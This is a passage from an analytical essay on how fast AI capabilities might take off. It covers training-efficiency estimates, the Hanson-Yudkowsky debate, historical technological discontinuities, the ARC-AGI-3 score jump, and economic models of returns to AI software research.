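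A simple comparison gives a lower rate than MIRI's. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training computation as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a two- to fivefold gain in training efficiency each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of two- to sixfold, and puts growth in the computation used for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. On those figures, neither better methods nor more computing power accounts for most of the recent progress.

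The computing power needed to match an older model depends heavily on which rate is right. After three years of threefold annual gains, matching GPT-4 would take about 7 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^25. A gaming card running at 10^14 FLOP/s would need more than 200 years to do that. After three years of 16-fold annual gains, the same card would need about a year and a half, and after three years of 60-fold gains, about eleven days. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites this whole range of rates and warns that limits on computing power would probably become unworkable if one consumer card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

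Low catch-up costs are weaker evidence that intelligence is cheap to create than they seem, because later developers can learn from earlier models. In distillation, they train a small model on a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with about 3 percent of the training computation. That 3 percent doesn't include the computation used to train the larger model. A developer at the frontier has no better model to copy, so advancing the frontier can remain very expensive even when catching up becomes very cheap.

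### Has the learning method improved much?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that the core learning method has barely improved since the transformer. He estimates that all changes to it since 2018, apart from the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than a tenfold improvement, or about 30 percent a year. Based on Gundlach's results, he thinks Ho's estimate of nearly threefold progress a year is mostly an artefact, because it counts the transformer's growing advantage as new progress each year.

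He puts most other progress into separate categories. Some innovations let models handle much longer texts, which he considers important but can't quantify. Better data and post-training also matter. Engineers keep finding ways to use their chips more fully, but they can't go beyond 100 percent of a chip's capacity. He guesses that this work might make a careless first version 20 times as efficient, and that a threefold gain might still be available many months later.

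Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips but, because they are hard to connect, can use only 40 percent of its chips' capacity, down from 60. Its engineers then restore the 60 percent. If the company counts this as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency and also counts all the new chips as extra computation, it has counted the same improvement twice. This is plausible, but Byrnes admits that he has no experience of training language models, while Amodei has a great deal, and unpublished methods could explain part of the disagreement.

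Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI's training run for GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while nanochat's costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests this breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning method) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600

He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show that his account is possible but don't test it.

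He is mainly interested in the brain-like method that he expects to replace language models. If researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency a method allows, a new method should become cheap soon after it first works, and takeoff should be sudden. If they need thousands of person-years to find the improvements, the method could stay expensive for a long time. He thinks the history of language models weakly supports the faster scenario.

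The evidence favours it only if we set aside the transformer, which Byrnes treats as a new method rather than a refinement of an old one. A working LSTM in 2012 was far from the limit of what neural networks could do with text. The first brain-like method might likewise come years before an advance comparable to the transformer. Image recognition might also be an exception, as Byrnes acknowledges, since efficiency there improved much faster than 30 percent a year. Even so, a 20-fold inefficiency would hardly matter if his estimate of training cost is right.

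### Scoring the 2008 debate

It is now fairly clear that Yudkowsky was right about hand-coded knowledge, one of the points he and Hanson disagreed about in 2008. Hanson admired Cyc, Lenat's database of hand-coded knowledge, and said that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects should want to import it. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing. He proposed replacing all the English names in an AI with random strings to see what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well, but he expected Cyc to be left with only some logic and a little arithmetic. Today's leading models learn from text and don't need Cyc.

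Yudkowsky also made the better prediction about which kind of machine intelligence would come first. Hanson thought people were slightly more likely to create it by scanning and simulating a human brain than by programming an AI. Simulating a human brain looks about as distant as it did then, while AI has advanced enormously. Both men were very unsure about dates, so this only slightly favours Yudkowsky.

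Hanson was much closer to right about computing power. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter far more than hardware, and thought a desktop computer of the time could probably run a human-level mind. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, succeeded largely because its designers used graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network in about a week. Over the next eight years, the computation used in the largest training runs doubled roughly every six months.

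Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a fairly capable model can now run on a laptop, and that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips. The laptop models are good evidence that running costs can be low, but they are weaker than the leading models and took far larger computers to train. The defenders may be right about the papers, but researchers needed better chips to do much of the work in them. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, researchers without those chips would also have struggled to tell which ideas were worth publishing.

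Hanson also expected AI projects to settle on standard designs and borrow one another's improvements. Yudkowsky thought designs would stay so different that a self-improving AI's discoveries would be little use to other projects. Most leading systems now use transformers, and an improvement to the transformer can help with speech, images and text. This makes it harder for one project to pull far ahead, at least while laboratories publish or leak what they learn.

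It is less clear who was right about whether AI systems can trade learned knowledge. Researchers can connect a language model to an image model, or average the parameters of two models that began from the same starting point. Both look like what Hanson expected. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky was right on this point, because developers mostly train each new model from scratch and reuse almost nothing from the old one. Distillation passes some of what one model has learned to another, but the second model still has to learn it by training on the first model's answers.

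Christiano sides with Hanson on the value of human knowledge. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero that learned Go without human games, as evidence that AI could discard centuries of human expertise. Hanson replied that he had always accepted that narrow tools could do this. Language models are far broader, and developers train them on a large share of what people have written. Christiano observed in 2023 that the systems closest to being useful relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly didn't create new knowledge. Models now create new knowledge more often than they did then, but they still get most of what they know from human text.

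Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky has clearly won their debate over whether AI needs a few insights or many. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways rather than a few big ones. If ideas are ranked by how much computation they save, the transformer is far ahead of everything else. But a list of what engineers had to get right to build GPT-4 is closer to Hanson's account, in which AI needs many insights. Yudkowsky later said that models like GPT-3 were simpler and more general than even he had argued. In the debate he predicted that human-level AI would work across many subjects, but he didn't clearly predict that its design would be simple.

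### How far language models can go

This history is good evidence about how hard general intelligence is to create only if language models are a step toward it. Byrnes believes they lack its core, the ability to figure things out over long periods. The evaluation group METR offers one way to test this. It measures the length of software and research tasks by how long skilled people take to do them, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to the METR figures that Tadepalli uses, this length doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023. Whitfill and colleagues attribute 46 percent of the growth to better algorithms and the rest to more computation.

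Longer tasks might seem to require exactly what Byrnes thinks is missing, but greater reliability could also explain the trend. If a model has a small constant chance, p, of failing in each minute of work, the length of task it completes half the time is about:

0.69 / p minutes

A model with a 1 percent chance of failing each minute has an even chance of finishing a 69-minute task. If the chance of failing is half a percent, the task can be 138 minutes long. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the task without adding any new kind of ability. Byrnes expects post-training to have this effect, so the trend doesn't contradict his claim. But it makes his claim less important in practice, because a model that keeps getting more reliable could do a lot of valuable work whether or not it has the core he describes.

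He has more trouble explaining new results in mathematics, because nobody had written down the answers for a model to imitate. But a proof can often be checked exactly, which gives mathematics some of the advantages that made Go a favourable case. Open-ended research would be a better test because the researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking. Much of the evidence about it comes from the companies that build the models. In 2026 Anthropic divided its AI research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each one. As Tadepalli notes, it published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't see which kinds of research the models can and can't do well.

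Developers' spending on expert data is some evidence for Byrnes's claim that language models lack the core of intelligence. A system that needs thousands of specially written examples for each new profession would fall short of general intelligence. But developers might buy the examples only because that is the quickest way to improve their products, and a model could also learn something general from them. His claim would look much weaker if each new kind of work required less expert data than the last.

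## Whether a cheap design would arrive suddenly

If general intelligence were cheap in all five senses, people would probably have built a weak version long ago. People find a design early, while computers are still slow, if finding it takes little research. If it also takes little computation to train, thousands of people can try it, and if it takes little research to improve, they improve it in public year after year. Cheapness alone is therefore a reason to expect progress to start early and be gradual.

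A design can arrive suddenly only if something holds it back while everything else it needs accumulates. It might depend on an idea that takes few resources to use but is very hard to find, or on a set of ingredients that do almost nothing until the last one is in place. Byrnes's forecast combines the two, since he expects his method to be hard to find and unimpressive if any essential part is missing.

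### Ten ingredients

Suppose a mind needs ten ingredients and researchers find one a year. If each ingredient supplies a tenth of the final ability, the system improves by the same amount every year and has 90 percent of that ability after nine. If all ten are essential, the system has no ability until the tenth year, when it gains all of it. The research takes the same effort in both cases, so knowing the effort doesn't help us predict which will happen. In an intermediate case, where any seven ingredients are enough for a dull but usable mind, people would see that mind three years before the full one.

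The all-or-nothing case depends on researchers being able to recognise a correct ingredient before it does anything useful. If they can't, they have to search whole combinations, and they lose the shorter search that Moravec got from settling a design in groups. A design that is useless until complete will therefore tend to be hard to discover, unless researchers have another way to check the parts. Byrnes's researchers would have one, because they could compare each part with the brain.

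Some technologies are useless until complete. A telegraph cable that reaches nine-tenths of the way across the Atlantic carries no messages. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes one attempt that failed after a ship had laid more than a thousand miles of cable. Until the first success in 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week.

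Aircraft crossed a similar threshold. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, so with enough range to cross the Atlantic it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Planes then got faster much more quickly than ships did, but they couldn't cross without stopping until 1919, when the first to do so flew about four times as fast as the fastest liner. People could have predicted this jump by following the range of aircraft, but it would have astonished anyone who followed only the record for crossing the Atlantic. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles, which are unpowered for most of their flight and so must reach thousands of miles an hour to get to another continent.

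A technology that needs several ingredients at once doesn't always end up ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* gives the example of optical cables, which engineers improved through a series of designs. Most new designs needed one major change, but the fourth generation needed three at once. It arrived late, and the unusually fast progress that followed only returned the cables to their earlier trend.

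### Spare computing power

When researchers find a missing idea late, they have more computing power with which to exploit it. The largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If a new method needs 10^24 FLOP to produce a capable mind, the same computers could train 500 of them in the time that run took:

5 × 10^26 / 10^24 = 500

The developer could also put all that computation into a single system, which might then be far more capable than one built with 10^24 FLOP. In either case, the overhang of computing power would let the developer go from the first success to a very large one without new chips.

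If the method needs 10^29 FLOP instead, nobody can use it fully yet:

10^29 / (5 × 10^26) = 200

If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, developers will have to wait about 3.3 years for one 200 times as large as today's, since 5^3.3 is about 200. In the meantime, they can train versions with 1/200 of the required computation now, 1/40 next year and 1/8 the year after. Unless those versions are useless, other people will expect the full version before it arrives.

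Spare computing power enlarges a jump, but it probably can't cause one. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, compares AI with a new audio player, which can spread to millions of computers at almost no cost but changes little because those computers already have a slightly worse one. Copies of a new AI would also matter most if nothing nearly as good were already running on the same chips. The more useful language models become before anyone finds Byrnes's method, the smaller the jump will be when it first works. But more chips will also be available to run it by then, so a delay could make its arrival either smoother or more abrupt.

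History provides little evidence about overhangs. AI Impacts examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event, such as a war or a ban, halted a technology while its main input kept improving. The closest match was the land speed record, which hardly rose between 1939 and 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft during that period, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car took the record in 1963, and the record then rose rapidly for two years, though it didn't quite return to its old trend. Progress might have been smoother even in this case if anyone had had a strong reason to build fast cars.

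The search found no clear example of an overhang, which is some reason to doubt that AI would leap ahead after a temporary ban. It is much weaker evidence about a newly discovered method, because the study excluded pauses that end when researchers solve a technical problem, and a brain-like method would end that kind of pause.

### Why nobody has found it yet

The main objection to the idea of an undiscovered cheap design is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. Companies spend enormous sums on AI, and a small group that could do the same work on a few chips would become extremely rich. Byrnes associates this objection with Christiano, who expects sudden jumps mainly in fields that few people have tried to improve.

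If Byrnes is right about how much computation training takes, the objection becomes stronger. The fastest supercomputer of 2012, at 10^16 FLOP/s, could have performed the 2 × 10^22 FLOP he estimates in 23 days. By that estimate, enough computing power has existed for at least 14 years, and many people could now afford it. It would be much easier to explain why nobody has built a mind if one needed 10^29 FLOP.

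In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely come from sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier. He gives a few exceptions: wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, and arguably nuclear chain reactions. He also points out that the Riemann hypothesis remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize. He says companies might or might not have proved it if they had spent billions trying, and a proof could still turn out to be short. His other example is causal inference, which confused researchers for decades before Pearl and others developed a simple framework for it.

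These examples show that a simple idea can go unnoticed, but most are poor matches for AI. Luggage makers weren't spending billions of dollars a year on making suitcases easier to move, as AI companies are on AI. The Riemann hypothesis has attracted serious effort, but nobody knows whether it has a short proof. Pearl's framework is a good example of a simple idea that came late, but it gave researchers a clearer way to think rather than a sudden leap in a measured ability.

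Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a better example than any of these. Physicists discovered them in 1911 and only gradually found ones that worked at higher temperatures. A theory from 1957 seemed to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, or 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found it at around that temperature in a ceramic, a surprising material for the purpose. The next year a related ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was around 125. An active field had therefore missed an important discovery for 75 years. A weaker version came first, as Christiano would expect, but it gave only about a year's warning.

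Byrnes's strongest reply is that the human cortex already works, so at least one powerful learning method remains undiscovered. This answers the objection that no such method can exist, but it doesn't explain why people have missed it. If neuroscientists and AI researchers have looked hard and failed, the method must be difficult to find and could take many more decades. If most researchers have been working on language models instead, it might be fairly easy to find, as the idea of putting wheels on suitcases was. The method could arrive suddenly in either case, but there is much less reason to expect it soon if researchers have already looked hard for it.

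AI Impacts also argues that a design's simplicity isn't enough reason to expect a large jump, because people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare. A contributor to *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* suggests some simple inventions that did cause jumps, including the Bessemer process, which makes steel by blowing air through molten iron. A few such cases show that simple inventions can cause jumps, but estimating how often they do requires counting the ones that didn't as well.

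### Jumps in other technologies

The largest attempt to count jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. Its researchers gathered suggestions of sudden progress from their own knowledge, online searches and members of the public, then looked for measures with enough historical data. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if they judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. In 38 trends, they found 63 events that put some measure at least ten years ahead. Ten of these events caused jumps that were both large and robust:

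| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *SS Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
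| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor of 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Only the superconductor and nuclear weapons depended closely on a recent scientific discovery. For nuclear weapons, *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* includes a contributor's argument that people overrate the physics of the chain reaction and forget the effort of producing enough uranium and plutonium. The telegraphs, the flight and the missile all had to cover a minimum distance to count at all. The other four were mostly unusually ambitious projects that someone decided to build. Grace thinks the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was built mainly because its designer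 thought it would be good.

The sizes in the table depend heavily on how researchers extend the earlier trend. Warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinite size within a couple of decades. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

The choice of measure matters just as much. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful as ordinary explosives of the same weight, but they weren't clearly cheaper for the same amount of destruction. Counting smaller and less certain jumps, trends in product features such as size or height had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for trends in all other measures. AI Impacts suggests that when people know a particular improvement would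 be very valuable, they spend more to get it, and the extra cost cancels much of the gain. This should make progress in economic value smoother than progress in technical performance, but it can't smooth out the effects of a discovery that nobody expected.

### How far the base rate can go

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to have jumps, so it treats its results as only a loose upper limit on how common they are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled without jumps in mind. Based on quick reading about each, it finds big jumps in 12. It assumes that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which gives 4 out of 50, or roughly 10 percent.

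That assumption has a little support. In the discussion of the analysis, an AI Impacts researcher noted that the group had investigated eight of the 50. The analysis rated seven of those eight as plausible big jumps, but AI Impacts found jumps in only three. Eight cases are too few to conclude much from, and Wikipedia's editors probably list technologies that changed the world more often than others.

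Even an accurate rate could give very different forecasts. Across AI Impacts' trends, a large robust jump occurred in about one year in a thousand. At that rate, AI would have about a 1 percent chance of such a jump in the next decade. But these jumps accounted for about 14 percent of the progress in an average trend, which suggests that the chance of a technology first reaching a given level, such as human ability, during a jump is closer to one in seven. The second figure is more useful for forecasting takeoff, because AI may make as much progress in a few years as other technologies made in centuries. Both figures are probably too high for a typical technology, because of how AI Impacts chose its trends.

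The 100-year threshold also works badly for a field that moves this fast. Epoch AI reports that the leading score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 100-year jump would be 1,400 points, yet GPT-5 scores only 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of a year earlier. A sudden gain of 42 points, or three years' progress, could transform the world but wouldn't count as even a moderate jump in AI Impacts' study.

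A commenter on the Wikipedia-based analysis gives another example of the problem. Around 2020, the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. A secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might have cost $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much. At the rate training runs were then growing, the project would have been just under four years ahead.

The study included only two AI trends, and neither had a jump of ten years. Chess programs improved so steadily that a lead of four years in 2008 stands out on the graph. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, though researchers had just two earlier years of results to compare it with. Yet it started a boom that changed the field. A new method can be important even if its initial lead is modest, especially when its main effect is to make later progress faster. Sharp changes in the rate of progress were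 common in Grace's study, occurring in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump.

### A steady index and a leaping score

Recent progress in AI looks smooth or sudden depending on the test. Epoch AI's index has risen in nearly a straight line for two years, but scores on ARC-AGI-3 jumped within six months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an AI has to explore, infer the rules and goals, and plan its actions without instructions (Buntz 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent. On 96 percent of the levels, it used fewer actions than the median person tested, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's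 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Both records can be right, because a steady gain in ability can produce a very uneven gain in a score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a standard formula to connect the two:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance of success rises near that difficulty. When ability is far below the difficulty, the score is close to zero and gains in ability barely change it, but the same gains raise it a lot when ability is close to the difficulty.

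Suppose ability rises by the same amount each month, enough to multiply the odds of success by about 2.6. If a model starts with a success rate of 0.5 percent, its successors over the next six months would score 1.3, 3.4, 8.4, 19, 39 and 63 percent. The first month adds less than one point and the last adds 24, even though ability rises equally in both.

This shows that the two records are compatible, but it doesn't prove that ability rose steadily. The index gains slightly more than one point a month, so each point would have to more than double the odds of success on ARC-AGI-3. Such a steep relation might hold if success in a game, as in Byrnes's 20-step problem, depends on getting every step right. Raising the chance of getting each step right from 77 to 97.7 percent would then raise the chance of success from about 0.5 to 63 percent. Otherwise, the skills that ARC-AGI-3 measures must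 have improved faster than AI in general.

Some of the difference between scores also comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The 62.7 percent is from ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. Astra scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared this with the 7.8 percent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. That comparison exaggerates how much the model improved.

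The harness results are also a small example of a missing ingredient. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with its reasoning preserved and its long conversations condensed. OpenAI chose the game and had an interest in the result, but the example shows how a model can have an ability that a test barely detects until someone changes a setting. The missing ingredient was already available, so the score could jump as soon as somebody used it.

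A combined index hides most jumps of this kind. Its tests differ in difficulty, so scores on one test start rising quickly as scores on another level off, and the sudden rises average out. A smooth index is therefore good evidence against a recent leap in general ability, but poor evidence against particular abilities appearing suddenly in the future. Whether progress looks smooth also depends on what the observer has already seen. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* asked whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs, who hadn't seen the earlier ships.

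Epoch AI found one sudden change in three broad measures. Reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024, brought a one-off improvement and then progressed two to three times as fast as other models. This fits Grace's observation that jumps and changes in the rate of progress tend to occur together. The evidence comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers easily. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. On that measure, models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers hadn't trained them for.

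Reasoning models also show how quickly rivals can copy a new approach. OpenAI introduced the first ones, and less than seven months later, by the end of March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on Epoch AI's index. By contrast, a brain-like method that needed only one training run to reach superintelligence would leave rivals almost no time to copy it.

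## Whether each further improvement gets harder

Unless a single training run is enough to reach superintelligence, the length of a takeoff depends on how much research each further improvement takes. In most fields this amount rises as researchers use up the easy ideas. In AI, the amount of research being done could rise too, because better systems can do more of it. A takeoff speeds up if the research being done grows faster than the research each improvement takes, and slows down otherwise.

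### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad expects AI researchers to have the same trouble, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research.

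He adds that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole computation runs only ten times as fast. Physical limits also matter, because the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. A new chip factory also costs billions of dollars.

Thorstad mainly objects that people who predict an intelligence explosion assume extraordinary growth without extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. A 1960 model extended the growth of world population in a similar way and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

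Chalmers argued that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. He also thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer. Both replies seem right, and Chalmers's example is far too little evidence for a rule about many rounds of self-improvement.

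But falling research productivity doesn't have to slow progress, as one of Thorstad's own examples shows. To keep Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry had to increase its research effort 18-fold. Effort therefore doubled just over four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If the chips had done the research themselves, in proportion to their transistor count, progress would have accelerated even though each improvement took more work than the last.

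Thorstad disputes the assumption that research ability would grow in proportion. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but he doubts anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

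This is Thorstad's most serious argument, but it depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a rating that rises linearly means that the odds of winning against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. We have no natural unit of intelligence with which to choose between these descriptions. For takeoff, the useful measure is how much more AI research a better AI can do, and none of his examples measures that. He also grants that diminishing returns may not severely hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His case is strongest against growth of many orders of magnitude, but a much smaller advance could still leave people far behind.

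### The argument from complexity

Computational complexity is the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. The writer Ramez Naam, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, uses it to argue that self-improvement would run down. Suppose a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design, and a team with an intelligence of 1 can build an AI with an intelligence of 2. The AI can handle a design problem twice as hard as its makers could, but that makes its successor only about 1.4 times as intelligent as itself. The generations then approach a ceiling:

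1 → 2 → 2.8 → 3.4 → 3.7 → … → 4

In an earlier version, Naam wrote that an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could only design a successor 70 percent as intelligent as itself. That can't be right, since its less intelligent makers had already built the AI itself.

The later version has a ceiling because each generation does a fixed amount of work and starts again from nothing. If each AI continues its predecessor's research instead, the ceiling disappears. With the same difficulty, intelligence then rises in a straight line for as long as the research goes on, but it doesn't explode.

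Naam thinks the difficulty might even grow exponentially, as it does for the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that results about this kind of difficulty usually apply to exact solutions in the worst case. Programs have found the best route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million that is within 0.05 percent of the best. Chess and Go are hard in much the same formal sense, and machines beat people at both. Naam's calculation also holds computing power fixed. If the computation needed grows with the square of a problem's size, a machine a thousand times as powerful can handle a problem about 32 times as large.

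These replies weaken Naam's argument without showing that better minds are easy to design. The complexity of designing a better mind is unknown, so nobody can derive its difficulty from theory. Naam's quadratic rule and any gentler alternative are both guesses.

### Where evolution stopped

Another reason to expect each improvement to get harder is that human brains seem to have stopped growing. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky accepts that selection for larger brains can't have been strong in very recent evolution, and that the returns to intelligence or to brain size may have levelled off. If evolution had already made most of the worthwhile improvements, AI progress might also slow soon after reaching human level.

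Several of the limits that evolution faced don't apply to machines. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which limits the size of the brain. The brain also uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system or muscles. Neurons are far slower than transistors. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as 5 million brains, and its owners can add more chips.

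Yudkowsky doubts that the birth canal fully explains why human brains stopped growing, because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survive. More intelligence may have been available but not led to more descendants. John von Neumann, for example, had one child, though many of his colleagues considered him the cleverest person they had met. If brains stopped growing because extra intelligence brought no extra children, that isn't evidence that extra intelligence is hard to produce. But we can't tell from skulls whether brains stopped growing for this reason or because larger brains no longer made people much cleverer.

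The longer evolutionary record is more favourable to Yudkowsky. A species that evolves a more efficient way to think can do the same thinking with a smaller brain or more thinking with a larger one. Our ancestors' brains grew, so the extra thinking must have been worth the extra food. Evolution also did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from the smaller-brained *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky infers that natural selection made fairly steady progress, and that a mind able to use each gain to find the next would have made accelerating progress.

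He acknowledges that selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time, so steady gains could hide some increase in difficulty, though he thinks a large increase would have made the record look different. The fossils show no sign that improvement suddenly gets harder at human level, but they are a poor basis for estimating how hard it is above that level, because evolution never reached it.

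### A model of the feedback

Economists avoid the need for a unit of intelligence by comparing research effort directly with its results. In the Forethought study of whether returns to software research exceed one, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define r as the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research ever done on it doubles:

software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research)^r

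To double the efficiency, researchers have to multiply the cumulative total by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Whenever their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. If twice as many researchers get twice as much done, each doubling takes this many times as long as the last:

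2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next few are as follows:

- r = 2: 12 months, then 8.5, then 6
- r = 1: 12 months, then 12, then 12
- r = 0.5: 12 months, then 24, then 48

Even with r = 2, each doubling takes 1.4 times as much research as the last, but the AI workforce grows faster than the amount of research needed. If r stayed at 2, the model would give an infinite number of doublings within 41 months. That can't happen, because r has to fall towards zero as the software approaches the best that the chips allow.

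The r = 0.5 case matches Naam's assumption of quadratic difficulty if research accumulates, and it gives the same straight-line growth. The results also assume that researchers don't get in one another's way. If doubling the workforce got only 1.4 times as much done, r = 2 would produce steady doubling every 12 months instead of accelerating growth.

Progress that is slowing down can still be very fast. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the efficiency of AI software first doubles in a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year.

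They don't expect software to reach its limit just above human level, because humans are probably only the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, rather than the most intelligent one possible. The efficiency of human learning also suggests room to improve. Training Grok 4 took roughly 500 times as much computation as a brain is estimated to perform by adulthood, so training efficiency would have to double nine times to match the brain.

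### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing past improvements in software with growth in the human effort behind them. Eth and Davidson collect estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (likely range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
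| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4, very roughly |

They then raise their estimate for language models to about 1 to 4, because the earlier figures mostly leave out better post-training and entirely new abilities. But past researchers had more computing power every year, so they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed supply. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2, each takes 30 percent less time than the last. The evidence is therefore compatible with progress either speeding up strongly or slowing down rapidly.

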